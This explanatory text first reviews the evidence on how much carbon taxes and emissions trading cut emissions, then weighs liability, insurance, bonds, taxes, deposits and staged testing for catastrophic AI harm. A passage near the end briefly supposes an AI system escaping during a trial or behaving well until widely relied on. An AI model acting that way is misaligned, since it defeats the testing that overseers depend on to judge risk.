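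Carbon pricing raised more than $107 billion worldwide in 2025. Emissions trading systems brought in over 70% of it, while carbon tax revenue fell by 20%, largely because Canada abolished its federal fuel charge that April (H2 Bulletin, *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*, 2026). The World Bank's *Global carbon pricing mobilizes over 100 billion for public budgets* (2025) reports that governments had set aside over half of 2024 revenue for environmental, infrastructure and development projects. Such spending can make a carbon price more popular, but each project still has to be worth its cost.

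### Why research may need a subsidy as well

Even a carbon price set at the right level corrects only the externality from emissions, and not the one from research, where other firms can learn from a discovery without paying for it.

Suppose a cement maker could spend $10 million developing a cleaner process. With the right carbon price in place, the process would earn the company $6 million and save its competitors $20 million. The company would not do the research, even though the combined benefit would exceed the cost by $16 million. A subsidy of a little over $4 million would make the research profitable. Raising the carbon price until the research paid for itself would also work, but it would make every other polluter cut emissions too much.

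A research subsidy does not replace a carbon price. If a new cement-making process adds $40 to production costs for each tonne of carbon dioxide it avoids, cement makers have no financial reason to use it until emitting a tonne costs more than $40.

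## Checking whether a carbon price cut emissions

The largest long-running test of carbon pricing is the European Union's emissions trading system, which began in 2005. It sets a falling cap on carbon dioxide from power stations, heavy industry and, since 2012, flights within Europe, and firms can trade permits to emit under the cap. By 2024, emissions covered by the system were 50% below their 2005 level, while emissions in the rest of the economy had fallen by 17%, as Bogachev and Venmans report in *The Effect of the EU Emission Trading Scheme on Emissions* (2026).

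Neither figure shows how much the carbon price reduced emissions, because European industry also went through a financial crisis, lost business to China and replaced old equipment for unrelated reasons. An evaluator has to estimate what covered plants would have emitted without the price. The evaluator also has to check whether the plants became cleaner or just produced less, whether the pollution moved abroad, and whether other policies caused some of the reduction.

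### Comparing similar factories

The EU's rules allow a fairly good comparison between similar firms because they depend on the size of each plant. The system covers plants that burn fuel if their capacity is at least 20 megawatts. If a firm with 30 megawatts in total has one plant of 25 and one of 5, the system covers the larger plant. If a firm with the same total has two plants of 15, the system covers neither. A plant's capacity is hard to change, so firms had little choice about taking part, unlike in a voluntary programme.

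Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, used this feature to study French manufacturers from 1996 to 2012. They matched 149 covered firms with uncovered ones in the same industry that had similar staff, output and imports. Emissions in the two groups followed similar paths until trading began. Covered firms then emitted 14% less than expected from the comparison in 2005–2007, and 16% less in 2008–2012. These reductions account for 28% to 47% of the fall in French industrial emissions in those years.

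The 2008 recession could have hit covered firms harder than the others. When Colmer and colleagues controlled for unemployment in each firm's area and industry, the estimated cut in emissions for the second period fell only from 16.3% to 14.5%. A more serious weakness is that the typical covered firm still emitted about two and a half times as much as its match. Stricter matching removed this difference but nearly halved the sample, and the estimated effect was no longer statistically significant.

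### Less output or cleaner production

A cement works can cut its emissions by 16% by making 16% less cement, but its customers may then buy the rest from another producer. They don't need to if the works makes the same amount of cement but emits less carbon per tonne.

Colmer and colleagues found no detectable loss of jobs or of value added, which is a firm's sales minus what it pays for materials and services. For the first period, the margin of error for value added was wide, from a fall of about 20% to a rise of about 12%. The evidence is better for the second period, when the low end of the margin was a fall of about 6%. Emissions per euro of value added dropped by about 17% in that period.

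Covered firms also seem to have invested more, mainly in cleaner production, which could explain why they didn't shrink. A new furnace is expensive, but it lowers the cost of making each unit. Permits never cost more than about $53 a tonne in this period, so firms had no reason to make more expensive cuts.

### Emissions that move abroad

A carbon price might make a European steelmaker lose an order to a foreign rival. If the steelmaker's emissions then fall by 100 tonnes and the rival's rise by 80, world emissions fall by only 20 tonnes. Economists call this carbon leakage, and the leakage rate here is 80%. If the rival's plant were dirtier and emitted 120 tonnes to fill the order, world emissions would rise.

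French customs records show no sign that covered firms began to import more or switched to more carbon-intensive goods. The firms also did not replace fuel they burned themselves with grid electricity. However, manufacturers received most of their permits free in those years, and permits were often cheap. Leakage could be worse when firms have to pay more.

In 2026 the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism began charging importers for the carbon emitted in producing electricity, iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers and hydrogen, according to the European Commission. The charge gradually replaces free permits, 2.5% of them in 2026 and 5% in 2027, and importers pay the same percentage of the carbon price. Suppose that making a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide and a permit costs €80. The full charge on imported steel would be €160 a tonne, but in 2026 the importer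 pays about €4. It will take years to find out whether the full charge prevents leakage.

The charge doesn't help European firms that sell abroad, and the EU exports about a fifth of the steel it makes. Bogachev and Venmans want exporters to be compensated for the cost of cutting emissions. Some politicians and campaigners object to subsidising polluting goods. Bogachev and Venmans reply that without compensation, dirtier foreign steel will replace European steel. This is true only where European steel is cleaner.

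### Later results from the EU system

Bogachev and Venmans extended the comparison to 2023, using plants in France, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. These countries make even quite small plants report their carbon emissions, which provides data on enough plants not covered by the carbon price for a comparison. They matched 1,101 covered plants with 1,806 uncovered ones.

| Period | Estimated cut in covered plants' emissions |
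|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 12% |
| 2013–2020 | 18% |
| 2021–2023 | 41% |

The 41% figure is much less certain than the others. Its standard error implies a range from about 21% to 57%. The sample also consists mainly of small plants, because large plants have no comparable plants outside the system. The results for Norway were inconclusive, and those for the United Kingdom depended on the statistical method. Bogachev and Venmans extrapolate from the 41% to a reduction of roughly 800 million tonnes a year across the whole system, but a sample of mainly small plants in four countries is weak support for that estimate.

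Other features of the study make the effect look too small. From about 2015, governments increasingly applied other climate policies to uncovered plants, so the comparison measures how much more the EU system cut emissions than those policies did. Larger plants in the sample also made larger cuts.

Studies of power stations need a different method because few stations are outside the system to serve as a comparison group. In *Mission Accomplished?*, Eslahi, Creti and Sanin instead predicted emissions from factors such as electricity demand, temperature and fuel prices. They estimated that the system cut power-sector emissions by 19% in its third phase, from 2013 to 2020.

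Earlier studies of single countries disagreed. Raphael Calel found no effect on British emissions up to 2012, although firms covered by the carbon price spent 20–30% more on research and took out more low-carbon patents. A study of Lithuania found no cut either. One study of Germany found a 20% cut and another found none.

### Sweden's tax on transport fuel

A national fuel tax applies to every driver in the country, so evaluators have no untaxed group there for comparison. They can instead build a synthetic control, a weighted average of other countries that matches the taxed country's emissions before the tax.

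Suppose a country emitted 2 tonnes per person from transport before it introduced a carbon tax, while two countries that never had one emitted 1.8 and 2.3. A weighted average of those two, with 60% weight on the first and 40% on the second, is also 2 tonnes. If they later emit 2 and 2.5 tonnes, the average rises to 2.2, which is an estimate of what the taxed country would have emitted without the tax. If the taxed country actually emits 2.09 tonnes, the tax reduced its emissions by an estimated 5%, even though they rose from 2 tonnes. In practice, evaluators match the path of emissions over many years.

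Sweden applied value-added tax to petrol and diesel in 1990 and introduced a carbon tax in 1991, which rose from $30 a tonne to $109 by 2004. Andersson (2019), in *Carbon Taxes and CO2 Emissions*, compared Sweden with a mix of other mostly rich countries and found that the two taxes together cut transport emissions by almost 11%. An earlier version, *Cars, Carbon Taxes and CO2 Emissions* (Andersson, 2017), attributed a 6.3% cut to the carbon tax alone.

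Yu's replication, also called *Carbon Taxes and CO2 Emissions* (2024), left out a country that might have had a similar policy and estimated a 7.7% cut in Sweden. The same method gave a 2.4% cut for Norway, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

Andersson also found that Swedish drivers reacted about three times as strongly to a change in the carbon tax as to an equal change in the rest of the petrol price. This may be because news coverage makes people notice a tax, and because they expect it to last longer than a rise in the oil price. Forecasts based on how drivers react to oil prices could therefore underestimate how much a carbon tax will cut emissions.

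### Combining the studies

Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations*, combined 483 estimates from 80 articles on 21 carbon taxes and trading systems. They found statistically significant emissions cuts in 17 of the 21 schemes. The table shows the average result and the results for the most-studied schemes, with prices in 2010 dollars.

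| Scheme | Average price per tonne | Estimated change in emissions | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's eight regional pilots | Below $8 | −13.1% | −15.2% to −11.1% |
| EU trading system | $20 | −7.3% | −10.5% to −4.0% |
| British Columbia's carbon tax | $18 | −5.4% | −9.6% to −1.2% |
| All schemes | – | −10.4% | −11.9% to −8.9% |
| All schemes, corrected for publication bias | – | −6.8% | −8.1% to −5.6% |

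Publication bias arises when researchers or journals favour statistically significant results. Suppose a carbon price cuts emissions by 5%, and each study's estimate has a standard error of 4 percentage points. Only estimated cuts of about 8% or more will be statistically significant. If journals publish only those, the average published estimate will be well above 5%. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues corrected for this by keeping only the roughly 30% of estimates that were precise enough to reliably detect a 10.4% cut.

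Piseddu, Brodeur and colleagues (2026) object in *The Power of Carbon Pricing* that this correction left in studies with poor designs, which the original analysis had removed only in a separate test. Removing these along with the studies the correction excluded leaves 13 schemes with significant cuts. The researchers then required each estimate to be precise enough to detect the average effect found for its scheme. Only nine schemes passed: the eight Chinese pilots and a trading system for power stations in the north-eastern United States.

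The last test is much harder to pass for a scheme with a small effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a study needs a standard error no larger than the effect divided by 2.8. The standard error can be at most 3.7 percentage points for an effect of 10.4%, but only 1.9 for British Columbia's 5.4%. A scheme can therefore fail the test even if it works. Piseddu and colleagues accept that the same uncertainty also prevents researchers from concluding that carbon pricing is ineffective. Still, their criticism shows that "17 of 21" overstated how much researchers know about individual schemes.

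The two settings that passed are also unusual. The American system appeared to cut emissions by 21% at a price of only $3 a tonne, but it started at about the time shale gas became cheap, which helped power companies replace coal. In China, cuts were probably cheaper than in Europe, and even a low price may have convinced firms that the government was serious about emissions.

The Chinese results come from the regional pilots and provide little evidence about the national system, which began trading in 2021. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues finished searching for studies in March 2022, too early for them to evaluate the national system properly. At first, that system gave power stations permits in proportion to the electricity they generated, so total emissions could rise with output.

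### Low prices and slow responses

Most of these schemes charged far less than economists recommend. The World Economic Forum (2026) cites work by Joseph Stiglitz and Nicholas Stern, who recommended a price of $50 to $100 a tonne. Fewer than ten studies in the meta-analysis covered schemes with an average price above $30.

Schemes with higher prices did not have larger effects in the meta-analysis. This doesn't mean that the price is unimportant, because almost all the variation in prices was between schemes, and cutting a tonne of emissions costs more in some countries than in others. Studies of individual schemes in Sweden, the United Kingdom and the EU found further cuts as the policy became stricter.

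Drivers and households respond slowly to a carbon price because they keep their cars and boilers for years. Earlier research found that a 1% rise in fuel prices eventually cuts fuel use by 0.31% to 0.85%. A litre of petrol releases about 2.3 kg of carbon dioxide, so a carbon price of $20 a tonne adds less than 5 cents a litre. If petrol costs $1.50 a litre, that rise of about 3% would eventually cut fuel use by about 1% to 3%. A carbon price of $100 a tonne would cut it by about 5% to 13%. The effect might be larger if drivers everywhere react to taxes as strongly as Andersson found in Sweden.

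A cut of 7% or 10% is small for a country aiming for net zero, but these estimates mostly describe the early years of schemes with low carbon prices. Studies that covered longer periods tended to find larger cuts.

### Free permits

Free permits covered nearly half of the emissions from power stations and factories in the EU's emissions trading system in 2024. In theory, free permits leave the incentive to cut pollution unchanged, because a firm can sell any permit it doesn't use.

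In practice, free permits seem to weaken the incentive to cut emissions. Bogachev and Venmans cite a study which found that, in the years after permit prices rose suddenly in 2017, firms with few free permits cut their emissions by 7% more than firms with many. Some managers may focus more on the cost of buying permits than on the money they could make by selling them.

Power companies that receive free permits can also make windfall profits by raising their prices as though they had paid for the permits. Their customers then pay more, but emissions may still have fallen. The EU largely stopped giving free permits to electricity producers after 2012.

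### Other policies at the same time

Governments rarely introduce a carbon price alone. In 2013 the United Kingdom set a minimum carbon price for power stations, and emissions from electricity fell sharply in 2015 and 2016. But in the same period the country subsidised renewable energy, tightened air-pollution standards and announced that it would end coal power. Some of the British cut may also have freed EU permits for power stations in other countries to use.

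Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, tried to deal with such combinations of policies by starting from emissions instead. They looked for sudden falls in the emissions of four sectors in 41 countries, compared with similar countries, and then checked which policies those countries had introduced or tightened at about the same time. They found 69 falls, averaging 19%, and could match 63 to one or more of about 1,500 policies.

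Most policies were linked with larger falls in emissions when governments combined them. In buildings, bans and phase-outs were associated with a fall of about 32% when combined with other policies, but only 13% alone. The exception was taxation, which here includes carbon taxes, fuel taxes and permit trading, and which did about as well or better alone in every sector. In industry in rich countries, pricing alone accounted for 43% of the successes.

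The method misses policies that work gradually, since it could detect only falls of at least 4.5% to 13%, so the other 1,400 or so policies did not necessarily fail. Some of the matches between falls and policies may also be coincidences. The database contains about nine policies for each sector of each country over 25 years, so a sudden fall would often occur near a new policy by chance.

Pricing did worse in the electricity sectors of developing countries, where Stechemesser and colleagues found no successful case. The OECD's *What works groundbreaking evaluation on the effectiveness of climate policies* (2025) attributes this partly to low prices. A carbon price may also have little influence on anyone's choices where the state fixes electricity prices or decides which power stations run.

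### Coverage and prices in 2026

The average carbon price has doubled in a decade to nearly $21 a tonne. Carbon prices cover 29% of world emissions, so the average across all emissions is about $6 a tonne. The World Bank expects coverage to rise to about a third if the schemes now under development go ahead.

India started one of the largest new schemes in 2026. It covers about 477 million tonnes of emissions in seven sectors, according to Down To Earth's *India among biggest new carbon markets*.

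EU permits are much more expensive than the world average. They traded between €77 and €86 in July 2026, when the European Commission proposed changes to the system (RiEnergia). The EU also plans a second trading system for road and heating fuels, but has delayed its start from 2027 to 2028. Bogachev and Venmans expect more opposition to it than to the first, because households will notice the cost directly. They consider help for poorer households essential.

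### Repeal

Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012, and Prime Minister Tony Abbott's government repealed it in 2014. It covered 60% of the country's emissions at about $24 a tonne. The few estimates of its effect have serious design problems, so the Australian case offers little evidence for either side of the debate.

Canada ended its federal charge on consumer fuels in April 2025 but kept its carbon price for large industrial emitters. British Columbia dropped its own consumer carbon tax at the same time. The federal government had returned most of the revenue from its charge to households, so rebates do not guarantee that a carbon price will survive.

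A carbon price can cut emissions less, even while it is in force, if firms fear its repeal. Suppose a cleaner furnace costs an extra €1.5 million, lasts 15 years and avoids 2,000 tonnes of CO2 a year. At €80 a tonne it saves €160,000 a year, or €2.4 million over its life, so it is worth buying, ignoring interest. If there is a 10% chance each year after the first that the government will abolish the price, the expected saving falls to about €1.3 million, and the firm keeps its old furnace.

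A government can also weaken a carbon price without abolishing it. *EU-ETS under attack?* (2026) simulates the effects of an Italian decree that partly removes the carbon price from electricity. In the simulation, costs fall at first, but the saving shrinks over time while the extra emissions build up.

### Comparison with voluntary action

The closest comparison is between industrial plants studied with similar methods. Aldy and colleagues found that American plants emitted only 0.2% less than expected after their parent companies set climate targets, with a margin of error of about 7% either way. That makes a cut as large as the 14% to 16% in France unlikely, but it is consistent with a cut of 6.8%, the corrected average for carbon prices. The evidence on carbon prices is also more reliable, because companies choose whether to set a target, while the EU determines which plants need permits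 based on size.

Voluntary energy programmes typically cut participants' emissions by about 5%, not far below the 6.8% cut from the carbon price. The main difference is that a carbon price applies to every plant the law covers, while a voluntary programme applies only to those that join.

Results for toxic chemicals, such as those from Responsible Care, can't be compared with these figures, because a 10% cut in a solvent and a 10% cut in carbon dioxide may differ greatly in cost and benefit. *Effectiveness of Carbon Pricing and Compensation Instruments* (2025) reports the average 10.4% cut in emissions from carbon prices alongside an estimate that only about 16% of carbon credits represent real cuts. These percentages can't be compared directly either, because the first is a share of emissions and the second is a share of credits. A plant that emitted 1,000 tonnes and bought credits for all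 of them would prevent about 160 tonnes elsewhere, more than the 68 to 104 tonnes that an average carbon price would cut. But the plant would claim to have offset all 1,000 tonnes, and it could stop buying credits at any time.

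## Choosing rules for harms that no firm could pay for

A carbon price works because firms emit a measurable amount each year and can afford to pay for it. An AI company might do no measurable harm for years and then cause a disaster that costs several times what the company owns. A lawsuit or a tax on the damage could then recover only part of the cost, and none of it if the disaster killed everyone. To deter such a disaster, the law has to apply beforehand, to risky conduct or to smaller accidents that reveal the risk.

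### A company with $1 trillion and a $5 trillion harm

Suppose an AI company with $1 trillion in assets has a 0.2% chance each year of causing $5 trillion of harm. A precaution costing $3 billion a year would halve that chance. It would cut the expected harm from $10 billion a year to $5 billion, which is more than enough to justify its cost. But under ordinary liability the company can lose only its $1 trillion, so the precaution would cut its expected liability from $2 billion a year to $1 billion. The company does not take the precaution, because it would spend $3 billion a year to save $1 billion.

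The law could make the company insure against the whole $5 trillion, at a premium equal to the expected harm. Or it could make the company and four identical rivals share any damages that one of them could not pay. The company that caused the disaster would lose its $1 trillion, and the other four would pay $1 trillion each.

| Rule | Expected yearly cost without the precaution | Expected yearly cost with it | Saving |
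|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Compulsory cover, insurer rewards the precaution | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Compulsory cover, same premium either way | $10 billion | $10 billion | 0 |
| Shared liability, one company takes the precaution | $10 billion | $9 billion | $1 billion |
| Shared liability, all five take it | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |

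The figures leave out the cost of the precaution. Both new rules make the company face the full $10 billion, so it would give up a project that earned less than that. But neither rule guarantees that it will take the precaution. If the insurer cannot tell careful companies from careless ones, the company has even less reason to be careful than it would without insurance. Under shared liability, most of the benefit of one company's care goes to its rivals.

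### Strict liability and damages for near misses

Under a negligence rule, victims of an AI system would have to name a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. That is difficult when the developer doesn't fully understand the system, and American courts do not treat not building it as a reasonable precaution. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, proposes strict liability instead. It compares advanced AI to other abnormally dangerous activities. Tsalidis argues that reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk and that a small number of companies profit from it.

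Strict liability would make the company more likely to pay, but it still could not pay more than $1 trillion. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could also greatly raise potential victims' cost of insuring against injury, by more than the extra safety is worth to them.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil suggests using punitive damages, which courts add to a victim's compensation, to charge companies for disasters that have not happened. In the example, the $4 trillion that the company could not pay amounts to an expected $8 billion a year. Suppose the same weaknesses in its systems also cause a small accident about once every ten years. If courts added $80 billion in punitive damages for each small accident, the company would expect to pay another $8 billion a year. A precaution that halved the chance of both kinds of accident would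 then save the company $5 billion a year, so it would spend the $3 billion on it.

This works only if near misses are fairly common. If a small accident happened once in 200 years, the punitive damages would have to be $1.6 trillion, which the company does not have. The company might also find a cheap way to prevent small accidents that did nothing to prevent large ones. Weil would therefore allow the extra damages only to the extent that the best ways to prevent the small accident would also reduce the larger risk. Courts would need expert help to judge that.

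American law allows punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and courts have no precedent for basing them on harm that never occurred. Weil thinks courts have the power to change both rules, but legislatures are more likely to do it. Companies would also know about the change in advance if it were made by statute, whereas a court has to wait for a case.

A model by the economists Chen and Hua gives the idea some support. In it, making developers pay more than the harm they cause in ordinary accidents can benefit society. But when developers can direct research at reducing extreme risks, liability cannot produce a fully efficient result, and regulation that limits those risks can do better.

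### When insurers reduce harm

Insurance usually gives people less reason to be careful, a problem called moral hazard. It reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections, conditions and prices more than make up for this. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance is most likely to reduce harm when the firm already had poor incentives, for example because it could not pay for a catastrophe. Insurance has less to add when a product harms its own buyers, because the seller is already careful for fear of losing them.

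Insurers have a mixed record of preventing harm. After laws in the 1910s made employers clearly liable for workplace injuries, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers to workplaces, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. But *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) also describes how lawyers supplied by some cyber insurers stopped investigators from telling clients what had gone wrong, because the findings might be evidence of negligence. This practice makes lawsuits cheaper but doesn't make attacks less likely.

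Nuclear power is the closest precedent for AI. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must buy private insurance. If an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all the operators contribute, up to a limit. The insurers inspect plants and rate their safety. By the 1970s they estimated that a serious incident would occur about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. A government report of the time estimated once in every 20,000 years, but the insurers' figure turned out to be much closer to the actual rate.

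The limit on liability made nuclear power easier to insure, but it weakens deterrence just as a shortage of assets does. If the law capped the AI company's liability at $500 billion, the precaution would save it $500 million a year instead of $1 billion. Critical safety incidents at American reactors have nevertheless fallen by more than 90%, and Trout gives insurers much of the credit. The government also licenses and inspects every reactor, so this record does not show that insurers could keep reactors safe on their own.

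Insurers are unlikely to offer the AI company a $5 trillion policy. They lost $32.5 billion in the attacks of 11 September 2001, and many then limited their terrorism cover or stopped selling it until the government stepped in. A $5 trillion payout would be more than 150 times that loss. OpenAI and Anthropic already struggle to buy enough cover for lawsuits worth billions.

Trout recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks and barring companies from insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries. Ideally, the few leading developers would form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The mutual could pay for safety research that each company would rather leave to the others. American insurers are also exempt from much of antitrust law, which might let AI companies agree on safety standards with less legal risk. But most of a mutual's money would come from the companies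 it insured, so the mutual could run out of money in the same disaster that bankrupted them. Trout works for a start-up that insures AI risks, but finished the research before starting that job.

A government could sell the insurance itself and charge each company according to its risk. It could pay for much larger disasters than a private insurer could, though not for human extinction. The charge would discourage companies from risking even extinction, because they would pay it in advance. The government would still have to work out which companies were dangerous.

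### Making rivals pay

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that the leading AI companies jointly pay any damages that one of them could not pay alone. The proposal is based on the American state funds that pay claims when an insurer fails. Each company's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from measures such as its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue.

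The companies would then have a reason to watch each other. If all five in the example took the precaution, each would spend $3 billion and save $5 billion. Five companies can reach an agreement much more easily than a town of 1,000 people. Friedman suggests exempting their safety agreements from antitrust law.

If the bill were divided by computing power or revenue, each company's share would depend mostly on its size. A company that took the precaution alone would owe as much for its rivals' disasters as if it hadn't. Companies that take the precaution would have to owe less, so someone would have to check which ones were really taking it, as an insurer would.

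Sharing the bill also creates moral hazard. Friedman's main remedy is to make the responsible company pay everything it can before the others pay anything. Friedman would consider exceptions, for example to save a company on the verge of a major safety breakthrough. In such a case, the rivals' payments might be treated as loans. Any company that expected such an exception would have less to fear from a disaster.

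The scheme fails if courts rarely hold the first company liable. It could also run short of money, because an AI catastrophe would probably lower the value of every AI company. If the five companies lost half their value, they could pay only $2.5 trillion of the $5 trillion.

### Catastrophe bonds and taxes

Investors could supply some of the money that insurers will not. In a catastrophe bond, investors put money into a separate fund and the company pays them a high rate of interest. If a disaster defined in advance occurs, the fund pays out and the investors lose their money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes these bonds for AI, with lower interest for companies that score well on an independent safety index.

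The bonds would raise little money compared with the harm. The proposal assumes that investors who expected to lose 2% of their money a year would want 10% to 14% in interest. Five companies paying $10 million a year each could then raise $350 million to $500 million, at most 0.01% of a $5 trillion harm. If a better safety score lowered the interest on one company's $100 million bond from 14% to 10%, the company would save $4 million a year, which would hardly persuade it to spend $3 billion on a precaution.

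Defining the disaster that triggers a payout is also difficult. A court ruling is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a certain amount of resources, allows a faster payout but may not reliably indicate a catastrophe. Paying out when industry-wide losses pass a set level avoids arguments about who was to blame but weakens each company's incentive to be safe.

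Taxes raise money more easily. Tax authorities already know how to collect and audit them, and Congress can pass a tax with a simple majority when other legislation would need more votes. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) considers several things a government could tax, including electricity use and revenue from AI.

None of them measures how dangerous a company is. An $8 billion annual tax on the example company's computing would bring its expected cost to the full $10 billion. The company might then train fewer models or move its computing abroad. But it would pay the same tax with or without the $3 billion precaution, so the precaution would still save it only $1 billion. Faivre and Cen also see taxes as a way to pay for the experts and audits that other rules require. For catastrophic risk, raising that money is a better reason to tax AI than trying to price the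 risk correctly.

### A deposit before release and a shared prize

In the earlier example of Tan's race, deploying cost $90 billion and a disaster would cost each player $1.8 trillion. A racing player deployed once the prize reached $100 billion, but deploying was worthwhile for the two players together only if the prize exceeded $500 billion.

Tan proposes making each player deposit money before it deploys. A player that released a system without an independent safety certificate would lose the deposit whether or not a disaster followed, so the penalty would not depend on any court surviving. If the deposit is *B*, Tan calculates that the leader deploys when

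*V > (I + (1 − π)B)/π*

This matches the best outcome for both players when *B* is 2*D*, or $3.6 trillion in the example. Tan accepts that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but smaller deposits also help. A deposit of $500 billion would raise the threshold from $100 billion to about $156 billion.

The formula assumes that the player loses the deposit only if the system turns out to be unsafe, which has a 10% chance here. If the player always lost the deposit for releasing an uncertified system, as Tan's description implies, the threshold would be (*I* + *B*)/*π*. A deposit of $360 billion, a tenth of Tan's figure, would then be enough. In either case, the certifier must be able to recognise a safe system. A government could demand deposits from companies, but no authority could force the United States or China to make one.

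The other remedy is to give the loser part of the prize. With a share *S* for the loser, the race reaches the best outcome for both players when

*S = (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D)*

In the example, the loser would need a 40% share to remove the reason to race. That share would rise only to about 44% if a disaster cost each player twice as much, and an equal split would always be enough. Sharing requires no deposit, but a winner that had become much more powerful than its rival might break its promise to share.

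Tan also considers letting outsiders monitor both sides. A leader could then wait when it saw that its rival was far behind. But near the end of the race, a side that saw it was about to lose might rush out an unsafe system, so Tan would combine monitoring with a shared prize.

### Testing before release

A price on harm can fail even when a company could pay it, because the company may not believe the harm will happen. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model a developer that is more optimistic than the regulator about the harm its system will do.

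Suppose a system is worth $100 to each of a million users, and the developer can charge them that much. The regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a full release would do $2 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $200 million, twice the benefit. The developer thinks the chance is only 2%. It would release the system even if it had to pay for all the harm, because it would expect to pay $40 million and earn $100 million from sales. Even a developer that agreed with the regulator about the risk would release the system if it could pay no more than the $100 million it had earned, because it would then expect to pay only $10 million.

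Now suppose the developer first tries the system on 10,000 people. The expected harm is $2 million and the benefit is $1 million, so the trial costs society $1 million on average. If the trial reveals for certain whether the system is harmful, there is a 90% chance of a safe release worth $100 million. Running the trial first therefore brings an average gain of $89 million, compared with an average loss of $100 million from an immediate release.

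Real trials may reveal nothing. In the model, a larger trial is more likely to be informative but exposes more people to harm, and optimistic developers choose trials that are too large. A tax could correct this only if the regulator knew what each developer believed, and developers would pretend to be more pessimistic to pay less. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) show in an earlier version that, under limited liability, a tax on the damage done fails altogether even if everyone agrees about the risk, and that a tax paid in advance still leads to trials on too many people.

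The regulator can reach the best outcome without knowing the developer's beliefs, by limiting the size of the trial and then using the results to approve or withdraw the system. A limit is better here because the regulator can't observe those beliefs, whereas Weitzman's comparison favoured quantity limits in some cases because costs were uncertain.

This result assumes that the regulator's view of the risk is correct and that the regulator can undo a release. If a release can't be undone, Guerreiro and colleagues find that the regulator's best option is to allow or forbid the system at the start. A small trial also gives little protection against a system that could escape during the trial, or one that behaves well until many people rely on it.

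The first version of the research, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), found instead that neither approval nor compulsory testing was enough alone, but that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome if tests were cheap. A government that introduces testing would therefore be unwise to abolish liability based on the later model.

### Licensed private regulators

Testing and approval need a regulator that understands the technology, and governments struggle to hire people who do. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete to find cheaper and better ways to check AI systems. Governments would audit the regulators, and each country could set its own goals.

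This should work best for harms that happen often enough to measure, such as fraudulent bank transactions. A clean record is weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe. With a 0.2% risk each year, a company has a 98% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster. Halving the risk raises that chance only to 99%, so the government could not tell a good private regulator from a bad one by its results. AI companies might then choose the most lenient regulator.

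Clark works at Anthropic, which the scheme would regulate. Ramakrishnan (2026) also calls for rules that apply before harm occurs, but would accept oversight by government institutions or outside experts whose neutrality people can trust. The overseer will need the power to refuse a dangerous release, because a certificate that every company can obtain does not reduce risk.

### What is already law

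Most of these ideas were still proposals in 2026. The dates show when each status was reported.

| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| Strict liability for catastrophic AI harm | Model bill (July 2026) |
| Punitive damages for near misses | Proposal that would require a change in US law |
| Compulsory catastrophe insurance | Law for American nuclear power, proposal for AI (January 2026) |
| Shared liability among AI companies | Proposal (October 2025) |
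| AI catastrophe bonds | Proposal (January 2026) |
| Taxes on AI activity | Virginia lawmakers have approved a tax on data centres' electricity use; national AI taxes are proposals (July 2026) |
| Deposit before release, shared prize | Proposals (May 2026) |
| Staged testing and approval | EU law provides for supervised trials, but not for the full two-stage system in the model (May 2026) |
| Licensed private regulators for AI | Proposal (early 2026) |

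The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI. The United States relies more on existing liability and consumer law, which mostly applies after the damage is done. California requires large AI developers to tell the government what safeguards they have, and protects whistleblowers. The state's governor vetoed an earlier bill that would have made developers more clearly liable for certain catastrophes.
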